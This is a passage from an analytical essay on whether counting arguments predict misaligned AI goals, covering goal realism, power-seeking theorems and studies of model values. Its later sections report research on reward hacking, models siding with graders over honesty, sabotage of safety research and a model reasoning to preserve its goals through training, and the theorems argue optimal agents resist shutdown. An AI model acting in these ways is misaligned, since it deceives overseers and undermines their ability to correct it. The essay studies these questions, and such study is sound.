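The rule also requires us to know what explains what. Smithson, in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, can't see how it would apply to van Fraassen's cube factory. When we don't know which level is basic, Huemer recommends dividing our probability among theories of which one is. Someone unsure whether AIs have goal slots could do the same, but would then need to study real AIs to learn how much weight to give a count of goals.

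### Goals as summaries of behavior

Belrose and Pope call the view that goals explain behaviour in this way "goal realism". They reject it in favour of "goal reductionism", the view that an AI learns many habits triggered by different situations, which people may find it convenient to sum up as a goal. They argue that an agent's goal can't change without some change in what it would do in some possible situation, which suggests that behaviour is more basic than goals. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive, since goals might instead reduce directly to states of the brain.

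The lamp example shows another gap in the argument. The marble can't change from red to blue without the lamp changing too, but the marble's colour still explains the lamp's state.

Their main example is a hospital's planning system. It asks a language model for *N* possible plans for an operation, and a classifier (a program that sorts things into categories) estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. The system picks the plan with the lowest score. It has something that looks like an inner goal, "avoid lawsuits", but what it does also depends on which plans the language model tends to suggest. If one suggestion in a million involves blackmailing the hospital's administrator, the chance that at least one such plan turns up is

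$$1-(1-10^{-6})^N,$$

or about 0.01 percent when *N* is 100.

Ten million suggestions would almost certainly include a blackmail plan, but Belrose and Pope don't expect the system to choose it. The classifier learned from old medical plans, in which features such as careful cleaning were associated with fewer lawsuits. The lowest score would probably go to an absurd plan, such as telling the staff to clean the operating room forever and never operate.

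So a part that engineers call an "objective" need not be what the whole system pursues. But the example depends on a classifier that has learned only the surface features of old plans. A classifier that could predict who would sue, and why, might give blackmail a high score. And a hospital that never performed surgery would still be a disaster, even if nobody would call that a scheme.

### Flies and black dots

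The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a similar puzzle about frogs. If nearly all the black dots in the air are flies, a frog that snaps at black dots eats as well as one that snaps at flies, so natural selection can't favor either aim. Fodor thought there had to be a fact about which aim the frog has, and concluded that the theory of natural selection was in trouble.

Rosenberg (2012), in *How Jerry Fodor slid down the slippery slope to Anti-Darwinism*, accepts that a frog's evolutionary history can't settle exactly what its snapping is about. He draws a different conclusion, that nature contains only the appearance of purpose, so there was never an exact aim for evolution to get right. Belrose and Pope say the same about training, which they argue only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. They consider such systems to be aimed at the right things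 "in every sense that matters in practice".

The difference between two goals can matter when the situation changes. If someone tosses black pellets at the frog, it matters a good deal whether the frog snaps at them. This problem arose with the CoinRun agent that learned to go right, whose goal looked fine until the coin moved. A reductionist can describe that failure entirely in terms of behaviour, and by Belrose and Pope's own standard, two goals differ if they would lead to different behaviour in any possible situation.

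The counting argument therefore doesn't require inner goals. Its proponents can claim instead that most patterns of behavior that fit the training are bad elsewhere, but then the parody about overfitting applies again.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that watching an agent in one setting only partly determines what it will do in another. They imagine a medical AI that knows treatment A works for 40 percent of patients and treatment B for 60 percent. It then meets patients who also take a drug that improves their blood pressure. The researchers construct two internal models that fit everything seen so far. The first implies that A will now work for 20 percent of patients and B for 80 percent, while the second implies 80 percent for A and 40 percent for B. An AI with the first model would therefore choose B, and one with the second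 would choose A.

An observer can sometimes rule out some of the AI's choices, especially if the new conditions were common in the old setting. The proof assumes that the AI always picks what it expects to work best. The two medical AIs have the same goal and differ only in their beliefs, so counting their goals wouldn't reveal the difference.

### What separation costs

Some AI systems have a separate slot for a goal by design. In model-based planning, one part predicts the results of each action, a second scores them, and a third picks the best plan. Engineers can replace the scoring part without changing the others. Millidge (2023), in *Orthogonality is expensive*, argues that we shouldn't expect powerful AI to work this way, because planning everything from scratch takes an enormous amount of computation. Many systems are "model-free", meaning that they learn directly which actions lead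 to reward. The same parameters then encode both their skill and their goal, and what they learned for one reward may be useless for another.

A fully flexible system also needs knowledge that its present goal doesn't require. A robot rewarded only for stacking red blocks never has to learn how much blue blocks weigh, but it would need to learn this if it might be given any goal later. Millidge thinks that people and deep networks both fall somewhere between full separation and none.

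A later version of *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes orthogonality in design, where people could build an AI for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, where a single AI could switch between arbitrary goals. Millidge's argument applies only to the second kind. It therefore doesn't apply to a paperclip maximizer, which never has to switch goals and could specialize in paperclips.

Some goals may also be harder to build into an AI system. A comment under *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis* gives the example of agents that learn to play Minecraft. Rewarding them only for beating the game fails in practice. Agents rewarded for exploring and gathering resources are much more likely to win, even though their rewards don't quite favor winning. With this training method, agents become skilled more easily with some goals than with others, which matters for forecasts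 even if every goal is possible.

### Slots in today's systems

Language models have a kind of goal slot that wasn't part of the older picture. A developer can write a goal in plain English, and the software around the model can repeat it at every step. One commenter on Millidge's post suggested that such models can pursue any goal that is plausible given their training data, or roughly any goal a person might have.

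Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a small version of this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a maze and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. Swapping the start and the goal did not significantly change its performance, so it could take on a new destination without losing skill.

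But the written goal didn't fully control the model's behaviour. In some mazes the researchers added a key that opened nothing. The model still picked it up in 17 percent of attempts, and 75 percent of its wasted moves went toward the key. They suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

They also looked for the goal inside the model. From its activations (the numbers a network computes as it works), they recovered a blurry map of the maze that usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. About 58 percent of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the map had been accurate.

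Changing the goal by editing the model's activations was harder. In preliminary tests, the researchers replaced some activations with ones from a maze where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Replacing them in a single layer had no effect, and the model's moves changed only when the researchers replaced them in every layer at once, either where the model reads the map or just before it answers. Replacing the activations where the model reads the map is much like giving it a different map, so the experiment is weak evidence that the model stores its goal separately.

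Experiments on other kinds of agents have had more success. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent for box-pushing puzzles that forms internal plans even though nobody built a planner into it. The paper reports that edits to the agent's first layer were very successful at steering it. These edits changed the agent's plan but not its final goal.

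*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) studies agents that take a goal as an input. These agents head for places whose internal representation resembles the goal's. When the researchers made one patch of the environment resemble the goal, an agent often detoured through it on the way to the real goal. When they gave a whole room a representation opposite to the goal's, the agent found a way around it. Giving an agent a separate input for its goal therefore doesn't guarantee that it pursues only that goal.

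Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that researchers can measure goals objectively. A mouse that runs toward cheese might want this piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. Each description fits, and anyone counting goals would have to treat them as one goal or as several. The mouse might also find cheese by looking for something yellow, in which case its goal depends partly on what the yellow things around it are.

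They also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's parameters which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly. This conclusion is too strong, because the parameters could contain the information in a form that the classifier couldn't use. Arghal and colleagues did recover useful information about a goal, but from activations rather than parameters.

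### Would long projects produce lasting goals?

Future systems may have more definite goals than today's. An AI that runs a factory for a year has to keep its decisions working toward the same result as conditions change. Suppose it has one habit of cutting costs and another of overpaying any supplier who flatters it. Training on the year's profits would tend to remove the second habit, and the AI might drop it on its own if it noticed the conflict. Ngo similarly suggests that agents look for principles to settle conflicts between their goals.

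This is a good reason to expect competent AIs to be consistent within a project, but a weaker reason to expect them to have one goal across all projects. A builder can spend a year on a hospital and the next on a casino, with equal skill and no deep attachment to either. An AI that takes its goals from written instructions might be similar. But it might also carry a lasting aim from one job to the next, such as getting good evaluations, which is the kind of goal people worry that schemers would have.

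### One design or the usual design?

The orthogonality thesis can hold on either a realist or a reductionist view of goals. A realist needs only one kind of capable mind that could have more or less any goal, such as a planner with a replaceable scoring part, even if that design is inefficient. A reductionist can say, without assuming a separate part for goals, that for more or less any goal, some possible system would behave as though it were pursuing that goal with great skill. The inefficiency Millidge describes would count against the strong thesis only if it were greater for some goals than for others.

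Even if AI systems have lasting inner goals, a forecast must still explain how training determines what those goals are. If goals are summaries of behavior, the forecast depends on which habits carry over to new situations. Belrose and Pope think training data makes this fairly easy to predict, but they also list as an open question which habits will prevail in unfamiliar conditions. If people supply the goal in writing, its content depends on who writes it, and the remaining risk comes from tendencies the instructions don't override, such as the model's tendency to go after a useless key.

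## Do most goals give an agent reason to seek power?

A strange goal isn't dangerous in itself. An AI that cared only about prime numbers might leave people alone. To get from "most goals are unlike ours" to "most goals are dangerous", the counting argument needs the further claim that nearly any goal, however harmless it sounds, gives a powerful agent reason to act against people.

### Many ends, few means

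The usual source of the claim that most goals give an agent reason to seek power is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. According to Bostrom, some things would help an agent "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. For example, an AI that wants to calculate more digits of pi will usually calculate more if it keeps running, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't fear death.

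The pursuit of resources threatens people most directly, and Bostrom thinks even a modest goal can lead to it. An AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep checking the count. Each check makes it slightly more certain, so it will keep devoting resources to checking until it has a better use for them. People could interfere with such an AI, and their bodies contain matter it could use. It might cooperate with them while that served its goal and turn against them once it didn't.

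These predictions are strongest for a superintelligence that faces no serious opposition. Bostrom notes that an agent without efficient technology, or with rivals of similar power, may find that expanding isn't worth it.

In *Instrumental Convergence*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare means that are useful for many goals to fuel, since drivers have many destinations but almost all of them have to stop at a gas station. They expect a superintelligence to hide copies of itself, build its own factories and stop people from creating a rival AI, out of indifference rather than malice. They say this holds for "almost any goal" rather than every goal because an AI that cared deeply about people would be an exception.

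"Almost any" is a claim about proportions, so it raises the earlier question of how to measure a space of goals.

### Eighteen ways out of twenty-four

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) made the claim precise without choosing a uniform measure. Their agent moves between a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent acts to earn the most reward. They ask how many reward functions would lead the agent to make a given choice.

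Suppose an agent is at a fork. If it goes left, it reaches a single end state, being shut down, and stays there forever. If it goes right, it reaches a junction where it can choose any of three other end states. The agent cares about its average reward over the long run, so it heads for whichever end state has the highest reward.

Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The highest reward is on the left in 6 of them and on the right in 18, so three quarters of the assignments give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown.

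The proof of the general theorem relies on swapping rewards. If an assignment of rewards makes the left state best, swapping that state's reward with that of a particular state on the right makes going right best. The swap never turns two different assignments into the same one, so the assignments that favor left can't outnumber those that favor right. Turner and colleagues show that this works whenever the options on one side include a relabeled copy of the options on the other.

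The simple case has three states to swap with, which turns the 6 assignments into 18. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli confirmed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) that such extra swaps strengthen the tendency. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who stays alive can reach thousands of outcomes, and Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

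Turner and colleagues define a state's power as, roughly, the best reward the agent could get from there, averaged over the reward functions it might have. If each reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the best of *n* rewards averages *n*/(*n* + 1). The left state therefore has a power of 1/2, and the junction 3/4.

Those two figures depend on spreading probability evenly between 0 and 1, but the 18 out of 24 doesn't. Only the order of the rewards matters, so we could spread probability evenly over their seventh powers or their logarithms and get the same answer. We only have to assume that swapping the four end states leaves the probabilities unchanged. This avoids the problem with van Fraassen's cubes, where each power of the length gave a different answer.

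The theorem covers optimal agents that can observe everything about a finite world. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would tend to resist shutdown, and they conjecture that the agents would also gather resources at the expense of others.

### Merging and splitting outcomes

The count still depends on how we divide up the outcomes. With *m* end states on the left and *n* on the right, the share of assignments that favor going right is

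$$\frac{n}{m+n}.$$

If we merge the three states on the right into one outcome, "still running", the share falls from three quarters to one half.

The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, instead splits the shutdown state into Dreamland, a large network of harmless internal states in which the agent does things like count sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. With nine such states on the left and three on the right, three quarters of the assignments favor going left. By the logic of the theorem, most agents would choose to enter Dreamland and stay there forever.

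Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders with two bad options. If they accept the result, developers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If they instead say that a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are nearly the same and value them alike, they can't treat every state as a separate chance for the highest reward.

The second answer is surely right. Three states should be counted separately only if the agent might care about the differences between them. A defender could add that a running AI in the real world would have much more to care about than a choice of sheep. That is plausible because of what we suppose the AI might want, but the theorem was attractive because it seemed to need no such assumptions.

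### Useful to have, rational to pursue

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects to the step in Bostrom's thesis from the claim that something would be useful to an agent to the claim that the agent will pursue it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow won't try to become one, because it would take too much time and would probably fail. Whether an agent will pursue something useful also depends on the time and effort required, the risks and the alternatives. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that arguments like Bostrom's also need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

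Gallow then assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence called Sia has desires drawn at random, with no outcome favored over any other. In a one-off choice between two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either. But Gallow finds three tendencies in her choices.

Sia somewhat favors actions with predictable results. If an action has only one possible outcome, that outcome might be her favorite, while the expected value of an action with many possible outcomes usually averages out to something middling. In Gallow's three-action example, she chooses the most predictable action about 38 percent of the time and the least predictable about 29 percent.

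She also tends to keep her desires. Suppose she can choose between prizes *a* and *b* if she keeps her desires, but will certainly choose *a* if she changes them. The three possible outcomes are keeping her desires and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, and changing them and getting *a*. If each outcome is equally likely to be her favorite, she keeps her desires two times out of three.

Finally, Sia tends to make choices that lead to more choices later, for much the same reason that Turner's agent goes right. Gallow gives an example in which this tendency puts her in danger. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Other things equal, random desires will make her more likely to play, because more of her possible plans begin that way. The example is artificial, since an agent that stays safe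 can normally go on making choices, but it shows that a preference for having options can conflict with a preference for survival.

A tendency can make an outcome more likely without making it likely. Someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't pick either. Gallow concludes that the three tendencies at best weakly support the idea that a superintelligence would cause a catastrophe by default. It is also unclear whether a world without people would offer Sia more choices, because many of the decisions anyone faces arise from the presence of other agents.

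Gallow's result about one-off choices does little to undermine Bostrom's argument, because Bostrom claims that resources and survival help an agent later. The results about sequences of choices are more relevant. They support part of Bostrom's thesis, but they don't show that an agent would harm people as a result.

Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler use their timing argument against goal preservation, the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow's results support best. But they conclude only that an agent can drop a goal without being irrational. An agent that rates every option by its current desires will still usually keep those desires, as Sia does, and the argument doesn't remove survival or resources from the list.

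### How much power?

Agents that want some power may not want enough to endanger humanity. Hardly anyone wants to rule the world, for example. Thorstad separates three claims: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

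The argument about AI risk depends on the third claim, and Thorstad thinks the theorem doesn't establish it. Resisting shutdown matters mainly when an AI is already doing something that people want to stop. Power, as Turner and colleagues define it, is just a good position for achieving one's goals, and those goals might be benign, such as saving the whales. Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), raises five challenges to theorems of this kind.

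Tarsney defends a limited version of the claim that agents seek power. He measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can bring about. He proves that if one position lets an agent do everything another would and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the first position, and may accept some risk to reach it. Survival roughly fits this description, because an agent that stays running can usually do nothing and get whatever would have happened without it. The proof doesn't involve relabeling outcomes, so merging or splitting them can't reverse the result.

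But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can then predict every choice.

His proof uses an example that needs only four outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. The other option lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2 and gives each of the others a chance of 1/6. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome should take the first option, which guarantees that it will. An agent that wants only one of the four outcomes should take the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Treating all outcomes alike doesn't rule out either kind of agent, so we have to know how common each kind is, which again depends on the choice of measure.

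Tarsney thinks the prediction that an AI will seek power is more useful when the AI has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome helps with almost any goal. The prediction is less useful when many agents compete, because seeking power is then risky and means giving up other things, such as a quiet life. One agent's power also doesn't have to reduce another's. If a group of friends are ordering pizza and each would defer to any of the others, each has absolute power over the toppings. When agents want different things and won't defer, one agent's power probably does limit another's, but Tarsney leaves the details to future work.

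### Training doesn't shuffle goals

Nobody creates an AI by assigning rewards to outcomes at random. Turner and colleagues say in a footnote that some of the reward assignments they count may be more likely than others in practice. They add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but warn that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Thorstad supports the first point with an example about himself. He assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the numbers would make him mildly enjoy robbery and hate helping, but he could not easily have turned out that way. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, most ways of assigning the values favor crime, but that hardly makes him more likely to commit one.

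His argument depends on something that keeps all the bad options unattractive together. Suppose training leads an AI to value shutting down on request at 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that it has 50 ways to resist. If the value it gives each of these is independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the chance that at least one beats shutting down is

$$1-0.9^{50}\approx 0.995.$$

But if a single attitude toward disobeying people sets all 50 values, the chance is 10 percent, however many ways to resist there are. A person's conscience is like such an attitude. Thorstad expects a superintelligence to have something similar, since it would need far less than perfect moral learning to prefer its own shutdown to disempowering humanity. That expectation is less convincing, because an AI could learn what people think is right without wanting to do it. A shared attitude could also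 lead the AI to resist, if it badly wanted some result and valued every way of resisting that would secure it.

Turner has since dismissed both papers as "irrelevant counting arguments". That seems fair as a judgment on what they predict about trained AI, but their mathematics still shows that an optimal agent can have reason to resist shutdown without any built-in wish to survive.

Other philosophers still give instrumental convergence some weight. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, maintain that it suggests AIs will seek power and self-preservation. Tarsney uses it more cautiously. In his reconstruction of the argument, if most possible goals favor power, developers about to deploy an AI shouldn't be extremely confident that they have trained it not to seek power. He leaves open how hard that training will be.

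## What do the values found in today's models show?

Bostrom suggested that, besides counting possible goals, we can predict what an AI will want from its developers' intentions, if they are able to give it the goal they choose, or from human motives, if it starts as a copy of a human brain.

Today's language models fit neither description exactly. Developers choose the training, but they can't write a goal directly into the network. The network learns from human writing, whereas Bostrom had in mind a copy of a human brain. A model could learn human motives thoroughly from text without coming to share them, just as someone can read many gamblers' memoirs without wanting to bet.

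Carlsmith thinks this knowledge still makes human-like motives more likely, because a language model learns what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean before its developers train it to act as an assistant. Later training can then build on those concepts. Natural selection, by contrast, could not have made people care directly about spreading their genes, since nobody had the concept until recently.

But human writing contains liars and tyrants as well as honest helpers, and a model that predicts text has to be able to imitate all of these characters, which researchers call personas. On this view, a model learns many personas, and developers need at least enough design competence to pick a good one and keep it in place.

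### Three forecasts

These ideas suggest three possibilities for the values of trained models. The values might be scattered, as if drawn at random from a huge space, as the counting argument, taken literally, predicts. They might be close to human values, good or bad. Or they might be tied to whatever training rewards, so that a model cares about its score or about the approval of whatever assigns the score. Each possibility implies different results in experiments that researchers can run.

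| What researchers do | If values are scattered | If values are human-like | If values are tied to reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train several models separately | The models want different things | They want similar, familiar things | They want similar things if their training rewarded similar things |
| Teach a model one bad habit | Unpredictable changes elsewhere | Changes you would expect in a person with that habit | Changes mainly where the habit earns reward |
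| Change what a model believes its grader wants | No consistent effect | Little effect if users want the opposite | The model does what it thinks the grader wants |

A real model could fit one column in conversation and another when it writes code.

### Do models come to want the same things?

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. They then gave each outcome *x* an average value $\mu_x$ and a spread $\sigma_x$, chosen so that the formula

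$$P(x\text{ over }y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

matched the model's choices as well as possible. Here $\Phi$ is the bell-curve function from Christiano's race between two projects. If one outcome's average is a point higher than another's and both spreads are 1, the model should choose it about 76 percent of the time.

The choices of more capable models fit the formula better. Circular preferences, such as preferring apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, fell below 1 percent in the largest models. More capable models also resembled each other more in what they valued, which would be surprising if their values were scattered.

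Similar values aren't necessarily good ones. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Presumably no one at OpenAI chose that exchange rate, so the result is also evidence against developers' ability to give models the values they intend.

Critics doubt that such numbers measure values. A model that has to pick one of two groups to save can't answer that their lives matter equally, so a slight sensitivity to wording or order may look like a preference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that language models' answers to surveys about cultural values shift with minor changes in how the questions are presented. A model's consistent ranking of imaginary outcomes also may not guide what it does when carrying out a task. The growing similarity between models is harder to dismiss as noise,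 since noise would not make separate models agree. They may agree because they learned from much the same text, which is roughly what inheriting values would mean for a language model.

A small experiment shows what can happen when training doesn't specify which values a model should have. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, set its own rewards. After each answer, Zhong asked the model for a reward from 0 to 9, without giving it any criteria, and used that number as the reward in training. Most of the 2,400 prompts were about the model itself or about moral dilemmas. Zhong ran this training 60 times, using two ways of asking for the reward. Every run started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order.

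The runs produced very different results. Some models claimed human-like feelings, others professed bliss or love of the universe, and one type expressed loyalty to the Party. Some produced strings of hyphenated nonsense. Others cheated by stating in their answers that the draft was complete, well structured and worth "a full Band 10/10." The model always identified itself as Qwen, made by Alibaba, before the training, but afterward its identities ranged from Llama-3, a rival model, to the Guardian Angel of China.

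Zhong calls this a toy project, and its setup is unusual because developers don't normally let a model decide what to reward. It is still the strongest evidence here for scattered values. But apart from the nonsense, the runs produced a range of roles familiar from the internet. They look more like samples of human personas than samples from all possible goals.

### From bad code to bad character

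Training a model in one bad habit can change its behavior in unrelated areas. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The fine-tuned model said that AI should enslave humans, gave harmful advice, and proposed inviting leading Nazis to dinner.

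In one control experiment, the code was just as insecure, but the users in the examples said they needed it for teaching a computer security class. The model trained on these examples did not show the same bad behavior. So the code alone didn't cause that behavior, which seems to have depended on what sort of assistant would write insecure code for someone who hadn't asked for it.

OpenAI researchers later reported finding a "toxic persona" inside such models, a pattern of activity that largely controls the effect. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behavior. At Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found something similar with reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating, such as rigging the tests instead of fixing the program. A model that learned to do this in realistic coding tasks also tried to sabotage safety research in 12 percent of trials.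 When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehavior went away.

The counting argument gives no reason to expect that a model that writes insecure code will answer unrelated questions like a villain. A vast number of possible models write insecure code, and writing it doesn't determine how a model answers other questions, such as whom it would invite to dinner. At most, the argument might have led us to expect some change in those answers. The connection comes from human writing, in which people who secretly harm those who trust them tend to be bad in other ways too.

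The same connection may help developers. OpenAI trained models by reinforcement learning on realistic conversations in areas such as health, law and engineering, rewarding traits that included honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. The trained models did better than a comparison model, which got the same amount of computation, on over 80 percent of more than 50 separate tests of alignment and good behavior. We would have little reason to expect training in a few areas to help so widely if each good trait were an isolated rule.

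Human psychology helps predict these side effects, but it leaves most of the pattern unexplained. megasilverfist (2026), in *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover*, reports on an experiment that trained models to have more or less of each of 24 traits and measured how the other traits changed. Before the results came out, people could submit theories of how one trait affects another. Each theory was scored by rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and about 0 for guessing, though noise in the data limited the best possible score to 0.85. When blank answers counted as predictions of no effect, a theory based on human psychology came first with 0.30. Its lead over several rivals was within the margin of error, and another entry beat it when blanks were scored differently.

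### Pleasing the grader

Reinforcement learning adds a different pressure, because the reward comes from a grader, usually an automated program that scores what the model does. Whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims for a high score and one that aims to help will do the same thing. Similarly, two goals fit CoinRun's training levels, and only moving the coin could show which one the agent had learned.

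The obvious test is to tell the model that the grader's criteria differ from what the user wants, but capable models recognize this as a test. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recognized it and submitted the code the user would have liked, which reveals little about what it would do if it didn't suspect a test.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoided this problem by changing what models believed. They trained the models on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts that described what graders, users or OpenAI's leaders prefer. The documents didn't describe how AI models respond, so a model couldn't simply copy behavior it had read about.

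At first they gave a model documents about one party at a time. This failed, because a model that learned that graders like some style of code might conclude that users like it too, and adopt the style to please the users. So they made two copies of each model and set the parties against each other. In one copy the grader prefers a feature *f* and the developer dislikes it. In the other, their preferences are reversed. Write $R_1$ and $R_2$ for how often the two copies produce *f*. The researchers measured the gap

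$$\Delta=\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader, and a negative gap means it sides with the developer. To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trying to please.

They then applied it to copies of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The features were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later copies sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, though the trend was stronger on some tasks than others. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's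 leaders, so training had made the model more responsive to graders in particular.

Another experiment involved honesty. The model had promised to be honest with a supervisor, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Stage of training | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
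| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The formula gives a gap of about 0.7 for the early copy and 4.2 for the late copy. This means that switching the two parties' preferences roughly doubled the early copy's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late copy's by nearly 70. In many cases the choice was explicit in the late copy's written reasoning.

The late copy kept its promise 91 percent of the time when it expected honesty to score well. Someone who saw only those cases would have called it honest. Before it read any of the documents, it broke the promise about as often as it did when it expected finishing the task to score well, which suggests that it already expected the grader to reward finishing.

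Training a model to cheat seems to make this worse. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to reward-hack. It shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

The o3 copies weren't the product the public used, and the experiments cover a narrow range of tasks. The documents may also have favored one party in a way the researchers didn't notice. But traces of the same tendency appear elsewhere. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of the training episodes sampled, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward in training.

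Only one of the three forecasts, the one about reward, predicted these results. The counting argument didn't exclude them. Yudkowsky and Soares included "your approving looks" among the things their barn-painting AI might have come to like, and Carlsmith listed reward itself among the goals that would score well in training. But both lists included many other possibilities, and the counting argument gave no reason to expect approval or reward over the others.

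### Why varied training might favor reward seeking

Training might arrive at reward seeking, even if it were one goal among millions, because working out what the grader will reward helps in every kind of task. A habit such as adding comments to code, by contrast, may help in one kind of task and be useless in another.

In an invented example, training lasts 1,000 steps, divided equally among ten kinds of task, and each time a way of thinking earns reward, its odds of recurring rise by 1 percent. A habit that helps with one kind of task gets 100 such boosts, which multiply its odds by $1.01^{100}$, or about 2.7. Thinking about the grader helps with every kind, so it gets all 1,000 boosts, which multiply its odds by about 21,000. That is about 7,700 times the habit's growth, so thinking about the grader could start out thousands of times less common than the habit and still end up more common.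 With only two kinds of task, the factor would be about 145.

*Physics of RL* explores the idea with a more careful toy model, in which reward seeking can win however rare it is at the start, if the training is varied enough. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research (which tests AI for scheming), OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, turns the idea into a general framework. It breaks down the change in how common a trait is into the separate training pressures that cause it, and the researchers checked it against actual training runs. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

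This is awkward for developers, because varied training is also the standard fix for mistakes like the one in CoinRun. Moving the coin around doesn't penalize an agent that always works out what earns points.

Reward seeking, too, can mean several different goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats it as one of a family of motives that training favors, and not an especially likely one. One AI might care about its total reward in the current episode, and another only about the credit that each action receives. According to the essay, real AIs probably won't have any of these motives in a pure form. More worryingly, the method used on o3 can't distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from a schemer that seeks reward in order to protect some other goal. So a counting problem remains, but it concerns a handful of motives that are hard to separate through training, a much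 smaller set than all possible goals.

A schemer would also have to think about how training might change it, and one model already does this. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, sometimes reasons that if it misbehaves now, training could make it misbehave more often later. It then takes this into account when deciding what to do. The researchers noticed this while reading transcripts of routine tests. Nobody had asked the model to reason this way, and the tests did not mention training or future models.

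In these examples the model seems to be protecting goals that it thinks its developers want, like Gandhi refusing the pill. So far this has worked in our favor, but a schemer could use the same reasoning to protect bad goals. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit grew out of elaborate reasoning about graders during reinforcement learning. If they are right, a model that starts out trying to please the grader can end up thinking about its own future values.

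### Does good behavior now tell us about later?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the optimists' case against Yudkowsky and Soares. The three, who founded the AI company Mechanize, point out that millions of people use AI every day in situations that never came up in its training, and that people rarely catch it plotting to kill everyone.

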